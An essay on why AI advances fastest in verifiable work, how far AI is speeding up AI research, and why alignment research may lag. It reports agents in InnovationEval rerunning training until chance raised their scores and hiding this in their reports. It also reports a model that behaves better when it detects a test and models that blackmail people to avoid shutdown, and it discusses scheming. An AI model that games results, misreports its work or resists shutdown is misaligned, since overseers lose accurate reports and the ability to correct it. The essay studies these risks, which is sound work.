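If developers' knowledge of the work were enough, AI should be nearly as good at running live systems as at writing code. AI companies employ many people who do both, and outages are expensive. But *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) argues that models still struggle with tasks such as reorganising a database while customers are using it.

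He gives the example of an Amazon outage in 2017, when an operator mistyped one input to a routine command and removed far more servers than intended. Some of them supported other parts of Amazon's storage service, which then took hours to restart. The written procedure was sound, but its effect depended on what the servers were doing at the time, so a test of the command alone would not have caught the mistake.

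AI tools have made more progress on the parts of this work that produce a number or a clear yes or no, such as forecasting capacity, speeding up database queries and checking configuration files. Engineers can also partly check a new version by giving it to a small share of users and comparing error rates before releasing it to everyone.

Beckett's account also suggests that the lack of a check is one reason for the lack of data. Programmers publish code together with its tests, but nobody publishes a similar collection of good and bad decisions about live systems, partly because there is no easy way to label them. Companies also keep such records private because the records could help attackers and competitors, so the two causes can't be fully separated in this case. Beckett argues from engineering experience and doesn't measure how far AI lags.

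### Rewards without a verifier

If other fields lag behind software because they lack easy ways to check an AI's work, software's lead should shrink as developers find substitutes for those checks. One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 20,000 medical questions, and separately did the same for science.

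For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model in training then produced 16 answers, and the judge scored them. GRPO, which developers also use for code, then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

In one version of the method, the reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, for a total of 2.9. An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, earns 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. The same answer might get zero from a test suite. Another version, which worked better overall, shows the judge the whole list and asks for a single rating from 1 to 10.

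In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
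| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but a reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the lowest and highest scores. Someone who knows the subject, or a stronger model, still has to write that answer. This method reduces software's advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because software already has tests.

The medical scores may also overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4o mini assigned the rewards in training and then graded the trained models, so a model could score higher by learning which answers GPT-4o mini tends to rate highly. In the main experiment, the best rubric method beat unaided ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

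*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone. Rubrics can even improve training in mathematics by penalising right answers that rest on faulty reasoning. These results make it unlikely that progress will stay permanently confined to checkable work, but they don't show that open-ended skills can improve as fast as coding has.

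### Does training on code improve other skills?

Software's lead could also shrink without new rewards, if practising coding makes models better at everything else. Early experiments showed little sign of this. Hu and colleagues compared 18 open models and found that training on mathematics, code or both raised scores by 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lowered them by 0.3 points on questions about medicine, law, finance and other knowledge-heavy subjects.

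The 18 models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained separate copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. The copies trained on mathematics and code each got significantly worse outside their own field. The third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy questions, the kind it had trained on. Practice may add little when a small model doesn't know the facts.

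*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science even when reinforcement learning trained them in other fields. Improving at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mostly required training in those fields. The paper attributes the difference to how much models had already learned about each field in pretraining. If that is right, data matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning draws out knowledge the model already has.

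Some of the apparent losses may be superficial. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code could make a base model so rigid in its output that the grading program failed to find the model's answers to other questions. It also found that mathematics training often hurt coding, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. So the results with small models depend heavily on the set-up.

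Experiments from 2026 with much larger models and longer tasks are more encouraging. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks, and the model's scores on six other coding benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 points. Before training, it tended to forget requirements, test too narrowly, break working features and conclude on weak evidence that it had finished. Training reduced these faults more than it added programming knowledge. Better work habits could also help with office work, but all six benchmarks were about coding.

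In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the other direction. They trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, rose by 5.8 points, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they did not isolate which feature of the tasks caused the gain.

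Programs checked the finished office files against several criteria, so this was still training with a verifier. The result suggests that developers can build useful checks for some office work, and that the skill of finishing long tasks transfers between fields. Whether coding practice improves office work remains open. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 4,000 coding-agent tasks barely changed scores on following instructions (down 0.48 points) and contest mathematics (down 0.20).

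### Could better learning make data matter less?

All these experiments use learning methods that need far more examples than a person does. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI systems became good enough at AI research, they could invent a method that learns a new job from as little experience as a human needs. Recordings of 1,000 people working for four months would then provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of such rapid progress in AI research.

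Training on one skill often fails to improve another, so a sceptic might doubt that a method developed on computer tasks would work in the real world. Forethought answers that a training method can work across more tasks than any one model it produces. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning method, mastered both games. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to understand string theory. The AlphaZero analogy is limited because both board games have exact rules, easy practice and a clear winner, the same advantages that software has over law.

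Companies may also refuse to share the data that sets them apart from competitors. Forethought suggests that AI developers could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate model for each company. It concedes that owners may prefer to keep control and that employees may resist training their replacements.

The sceptic's best point is about timing, because AI must become very good at AI research before it can invent the better method, and it has to get there using today's methods. Forethought accepts that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay this. There is plenty of code to learn from but little record of good research judgement, and skills from reinforcement learning still transfer weakly. Models would also have to learn new techniques without the millions of articles and programs from which current models learned the old ones. Forethought's judgement, which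 is not based on measurement, is that these later obstacles would slow progress less than twofold.

If models learned more efficiently, the abundance of code would give software less of an advantage. Software would lose the advantage of automatic tests only if models could also learn from a few examples and a supervisor's comments, as trainee lawyers do.

### What would change the ranking

The comparison suggests that the most important cause is having checks that can score many attempts, when each attempt takes few resources. Plentiful data comes second, because a model has to succeed sometimes before practice can improve it. Customer demand and developers' knowledge of the work help explain how much companies invested and how fast they moved, but mathematics advanced without many customers, and work on live systems lags despite developers' expertise. This ranking is based on seven kinds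 of work whose causes overlap, so it is better evidence that some causes aren't sufficient than of exactly how much each one contributed.

Fast progress on work that only people can judge would be the strongest evidence against the verification explanation. If models trained with rubrics learned to design evaluations or draft contracts as well as experts, and did so as fast as they have recently improved at software, easy verification would look much less important. The judges would have to be people whose preferences were not used in training.

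Developers' interest would deserve more weight if AI stayed weak in a field that AI companies had ignored, even though it had good automatic checks, plenty of data and practice that takes few resources. Researchers could test the usual explanation for software's lead directly by training the same model on two kinds of work, one with automatic tests and one without, with equal budgets and equally skilled experts for each. Outside specialists would grade both. If the model improved equally at both, the usual explanation would be wrong.

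## From automated coding to faster AI research

Agents now write much of the code at the companies that develop AI. The second claim in the safety argument is that this makes AI improve faster. That requires faster coding to speed up researchers, and faster researchers to produce better models sooner. Some of the gain is lost at each step, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and AI progress also depends on things other than researchers.

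### The work that coding agents leave over

Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and an agent makes it 10 times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and 5 hours of coding, so the researcher finishes it about 1.8 times as fast (100 / 55). The general formula is

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of time that coding used to take and s is how many times faster coding has become. When p is one half, the result can never exceed 2, even if coding takes no time at all. Better coding agents soon stop helping much. An agent that codes 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall figure only from 1.8 to 1.98.

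The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a large loss of this kind in ordinary software development. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Someone still has to decide what a new version should contain, review it and prepare it for users.

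The formula assumes that people keep doing the same projects with the same amount of code in each, which may not hold in research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. If some of those extra experiments are useful, the gain is larger than the formula allows.

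### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. (Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.) He starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

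research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

That is more than the limit of 2 in the earlier calculation, because the Cobb–Douglas formula allows researchers to use more code per unit of other work. The eightfold rise in code is evidence that they do. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. So either Anthropic's researchers have changed how they work, or much of the extra code is worth little.

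Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other research work. The result hardly changed.

| Can code replace other work? | Speed-up in coding that the eightfold rise implies | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity of 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1, the Cobb–Douglas case) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (elasticity of 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

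In the first row, coding has become so fast that researchers spend most of their day on other work, including the work that limits their progress. In the last row, coding has sped up less, but researchers do far more of it because it can replace other work. The two effects nearly cancel because code output happens to have grown by a factor close to e², or about 7.4. The estimate would be less stable if output had grown 3-fold or 50-fold.

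The result is more sensitive to assumptions about the code itself. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.8 brings the uplift to about 2. People also now write programs they would never have bothered with before, such as one that charts the dependencies between tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and it would be higher if AI also helps with the rest of the job.

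The figures from ordinary software suggest more caution. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, a 2.8-fold rise in coding and a 1.3-fold rise in releases correspond to a β of about a quarter. With that β, eight times as much code would make researchers only 1.7 times as productive. The comparison is rough, because the 180% rise in coding was the top of the range and a software release is not a research result. But it shows how much Kwa's answer depends on β, which he got by asking people what seemed reasonable.

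### What researchers say about their own speed

Researchers give higher estimates when asked directly, but there are good reasons to distrust those estimates. In METR's early 2025 trial, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; see METR's 2026 update on the experiment).

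The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR thinks developers were likely working faster with AI by early 2026, but it had trouble measuring the change. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Kwa also notes that by then developers liked using AI too much to accept a trial that would take it away.

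In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. The difference is plausible, since people can quickly do a lot of work that isn't worth much. The same participants estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, close to the period when the trial had found a slowdown. The trial had different participants, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the survey's later figures as well.

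Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. In Anthropic's own survey in March 2026, the median answer was 4 times as much output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would do equally well with no AI assistance if every technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely at the time. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting about 12 times as much output on average in informal emoji polls on Slack. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

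OpenAI has published a measure of activity instead. By mid-August 2026, its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that use had grown since January in every category of research activity that the company tracks. These figures are harder to inflate than an opinion, but they measure the amount of agent work and not its value, so work that a researcher throws away counts as much as work that leads to a better model.

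### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Because researchers' speed is so hard to measure, it makes sense to check whether the models are improving faster. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic also gave them scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using each one. They did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly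 used to analyse the data.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
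| Range across other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the next row comes mainly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. According to Brinsa, most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the estimate were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain.

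METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make its own scores the better guide. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

Unreleased models strengthen the case that the rate of progress has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate. The internal models released to staff since then don't fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

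### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR says it can confidently rule out faster growth in training compute, once the most obvious reason for a company to speed up. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

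If the pace went from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the difference, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say where it had relied on redacted material, and wrote that readers have to depend on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, even with full access to it.

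Some facts about the process affect how far to trust that judgement. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. That gives it a reason to be gentle with the company, but no obvious reason to overstate the acceleration. Midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

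The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or a model can grade. METR gives this as one reason it might be overstating the change, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), a report for the Associated Press. Models do much worse on the real tasks of AI companies' staff than on benchmarks, so progress on messier work may not have doubled.

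### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company does as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when two conditions hold. First, capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

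Anthropic's statements moved closer to that threshold during 2026. In February the company published a risk report that covered automated R&D, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In April Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public August report but put it below a doubling.

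The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and concluded that the public version understated how much was going on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

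By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

That reading is reasonable but not certain. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic's progress was slow for a time before late 2025, as METR thinks possible, its best earlier rate was higher than the average, and the recent pace may be less than twice that rate. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, so the average may include progress that the policy's baseline would exclude.

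### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works backwards in four steps to estimate how much more.

1. Overall progress doubles. Cotra measures capabilities by "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power counts as a gain of 2.

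2. Algorithms must then improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because training compute is still growing at its old rate. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, each year brought 0.5 units from algorithms and 0.5 from compute. For the total to reach 2 with compute still at 0.5, algorithms have to supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If they used to supply two-thirds, the answer is 2.5. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, since the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

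3. Researchers' labour must be about 4 to 9 times as productive. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments use computing power of their own. Cotra uses another Cobb–Douglas formula and gives the two inputs equal weight, so that

   pace of algorithmic progress = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute grows no faster than it used to, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, so the low-end gain of 2x requires 4x the labour and the high-end gain of 3x requires 9x.

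4. The uplift needed today is higher again, perhaps about 10. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and at a faster pace they use them up sooner. Suppose that a company used to keep a steady pace by doubling its research effort every year. At three times the pace, it gets through three years' worth of increasing difficulty in one year, so its effort would have to grow eightfold. Hiring can't supply that, and AI has to make up the difference.

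An uplift of 10 in this sense means that each researcher does everything ten times faster. This is different from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results.

### How much the answer moves

Cotra's equal weights are a simplification. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Kwa cites, has suggested that labour might have a weight of about 0.55. For any labour weight a, step 3 requires an uplift equal to the algorithmic gain raised to the power 1/a.

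| Weight on labour | Uplift needed if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Uplift needed if they improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

Using Greenblatt's weight on labour changes the answer little, but lower weights change it a lot. If experiment compute matters much more than labour, researchers would have to be working tens of times faster to account for the doubling. That speedup seems so unlikely that it would be more reasonable to doubt the doubling, or AI's part in it, than to believe researchers had sped up that much.

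The starting figure matters just as much. If the weights are equal, algorithms supplied half of past progress, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, METR's central estimate of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 6. The figure of 1.4, for all developers, requires only 2.7. The ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9, require about 1.3 and 16. All of these calculations leave out step 4.

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. With a range this wide, the agreement could easily be luck, and the polls were not a reliable measure.

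Kwa's estimate fits less well. By Cotra's method, his uplift of 2.8 would make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Timing may explain some of the gap, because Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and METR's assessment runs to October, when staff had stronger models. He also counted only the help researchers get with coding. If these differences don't explain enough of the gap, either AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes or at least one of these simple formulas is wrong.

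Kwa himself gets a higher figure from the same uplift, 2.8^0.55 or about 1.8, because he applies Greenblatt's weight to all AI progress without first separating out training compute. Two people at the same organisation therefore get 1.3 and 1.8 from the same estimate of research uplift and the same kind of formula, because they count different things as inputs to research.

### Agents that tried to make a discovery

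METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. It mostly helps people. Epoch AI tested the harder case, in which an agent has to carry a research project from the first idea to the final result.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes during training. The two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each started from a strong existing method and had to invent a training technique that improved on it, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the agents' gains with those from SDPO.

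Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, Sol's technique achieved only 15% of the gain, and Sol seemed to have copied methods it had already learned.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. The logs show that they understood this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its report. A person would therefore have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

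Newer models still did not match the SDPO paper, although it was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This is the most surprising result, because agents are supposed to be good at implementing known ideas.

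InnovationEval used a single discovery, and stronger models have since overtaken both agents in the main test. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The experiment also doesn't contradict METR's assessment. An agent that can't finish a project alone can still save a researcher weeks of work if the researcher picks the idea, notices when the agent is pursuing random noise, and tells it to stop. But the result does count against the assumption that the remaining human part of the work is about to disappear.

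### Computing power as the bottleneck

Even perfect automated researchers would need computers to test their ideas. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that automating AI R&D alone would not speed up AI progress very much. Research needs more than labour, and a shortage of another input, such as computing power for experiments, would limit how much extra labour could help.

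Cotra's formula allows for this only in part. In a Cobb–Douglas function, more labour always helps, and enough of it can make up for any shortage of computing power. Suppose instead that the two are harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, as in the first row of Kwa's table. With equal weights and no extra computing power, the formula becomes

pace of algorithmic progress = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / labour uplift)

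This is the same formula as for the researcher who spends half the day coding. An uplift of 10 makes algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, and no uplift can make them improve more than twice as fast.

METR's findings are evidence against a limit that low. For AI to have doubled overall progress, algorithms would have to be improving at least 2.5 times as fast, which this version of the formula rules out. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding Anthropic back, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Even if METR is right about training compute, Anthropic could have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the faster progress without any help from AI.

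A weaker form of the objection holds in any case. If experiments had a weight of one-fifth in the formula instead of one-half, algorithms could improve at most 5 times as fast, and we couldn't detect that limit from anything measured so far. An uplift of 10 would make algorithms improve about 3.6 times as fast, and an uplift of 100 would raise that only to 4.8. Agents may also raise the limit by getting more out of each experiment, for instance by catching a bug before an expensive run begins.

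Computing power is also growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. With a weight of 0.45, that growth increases the total input to research about 1.6-fold each year, before AI adds anything. A bottleneck of this kind would tie the pace of progress to the supply of chips, which is still growing quickly.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

So far AI has, at most, caused a one-time increase in the speed of progress. The more extreme worry is that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people in almost every field.

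In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 piece in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models this feedback and whether it could be strong enough to sustain itself. In a simple version of the question, the answer depends on how much research speeds up as models improve and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose that whenever algorithms become twice as efficient, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour also doubles. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, and no extra computing power, research then goes √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. If the next doubling in efficiency takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, it arrives in 1.3 / 1.41, or 92%, of the time the last one took. The one after that comes sooner still, and progress keeps accelerating. If the next doubling instead takes 1.6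 times as much research, it takes 113% of the time, and the acceleration dies out unless more computing power makes up for it.

Those two futures differ because of a modest change in a number that nobody has measured well. One year of faster progress at one company is too little to estimate it from, particularly when other factors helped start the acceleration. The assumption that uplift doubles along with efficiency is just as uncertain. Coding agents may have already delivered the largest gains from automating implementation, in which case further uplift has to come from research judgement, where agents such as those in InnovationEval are weak. Anthropic's researchers, however, told METR they saw "signs of life" that models may soon contribute more on their own.

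Forecasters have recently been too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. In February 2026, Kwa had used a simple model to estimate that AI R&D would be 99% automated around 2032. Todd's and Kwa's forecasts both depend on extending a trend into the parts of research that AI has so far done worst.

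## The argument that oversight will be automated later

If AI sped up safety research as much as capabilities research, faster progress would be easier to manage. The argument that it won't runs as follows:

1. AI learns to do crisp tasks before fuzzy ones.
2. More of the work that matters in safety research is fuzzy.
3. AI therefore speeds up capabilities research first.
4. While safety research lags, developers build stronger models that they understand less well.

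Some evidence supports the first two claims. Whether there will be a lag, and how large it would be, is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Fuzzy tasks, unlike crisp ones, lack clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

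Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People would struggle to define what a bus looks like, but they can reliably tell whether a photograph shows one, so a developer can train a model on their answers. Judging a scientific theory is much harder. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A model trained on physicists' judgements from 1880 would have learned to rate the aether theory as correct.

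AI already does some fuzzy tasks well, such as writing, which seems to contradict the claim that it learns crisp tasks first. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can usually tell good writing from bad, so their feedback is a reliable training signal. AI's success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how well it will learn tasks where people's feedback is wrong. The narrower claim that AI should be slow to learn work people can't judge reliably is more convincing than the same claim about all fuzzy work.

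Experience at Anthropic fits the narrower claim. Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's alignment researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of the year applying scalable oversight to them. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge well alone. The researchers don't know why it failed, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had known answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning. If so, the failure may reveal more about those tasks than about fuzzy work as a whole.

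Developers could also train a model on an easier related task and hope the skill carries over. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model learns from a faulty measure. Developers can't easily find this out, because nobody can reliably score the new tests either.

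### Why researchers can't measure alignment directly

A researcher can test whether a model has become better at programming by giving it programs to write. The equivalent test of a very capable model's alignment would be to give it a real opportunity to do serious harm and see whether the model takes it.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company that wants an AI to make money can test it with a simulated trading account, then with a real one, and then by having it try to raise the value of a whole business. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but the company would probably survive a bad result and learn from it. The most direct test of a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

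Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as staged scenarios, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. Judging how much these reveal about a stronger model in real use is fuzzy and hard to supervise.

Models that recognise tests are harder still to evaluate. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but detectors that read its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed this internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. So the ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was, though apparently not by much.

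Leike gives the best reason to doubt that alignment is so hard to measure. Anthropic uses automated auditing, in which one AI puts the model under test in scenarios that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges its behaviour. By this measure, the Claude models from September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May. Anthropic also added training data to reduce "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to prevent a shutdown, and the measured rate of this behaviour fell to essentially zero.

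Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect, and says current methods work because people can still read and understand what models do. Once people can't, improving the score would mean optimising a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His evidence is therefore about today's models, whose alignment developers can measure fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about models much more capable than the people checking them, and developers may not be able to measure the alignment of those.

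### Ten reassuring papers can be worth little more than one

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to combine many proxies into a single judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. In their version, it is an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. In their example, ten research papers each provide evidence against scheming. If the papers share an assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than they appear.

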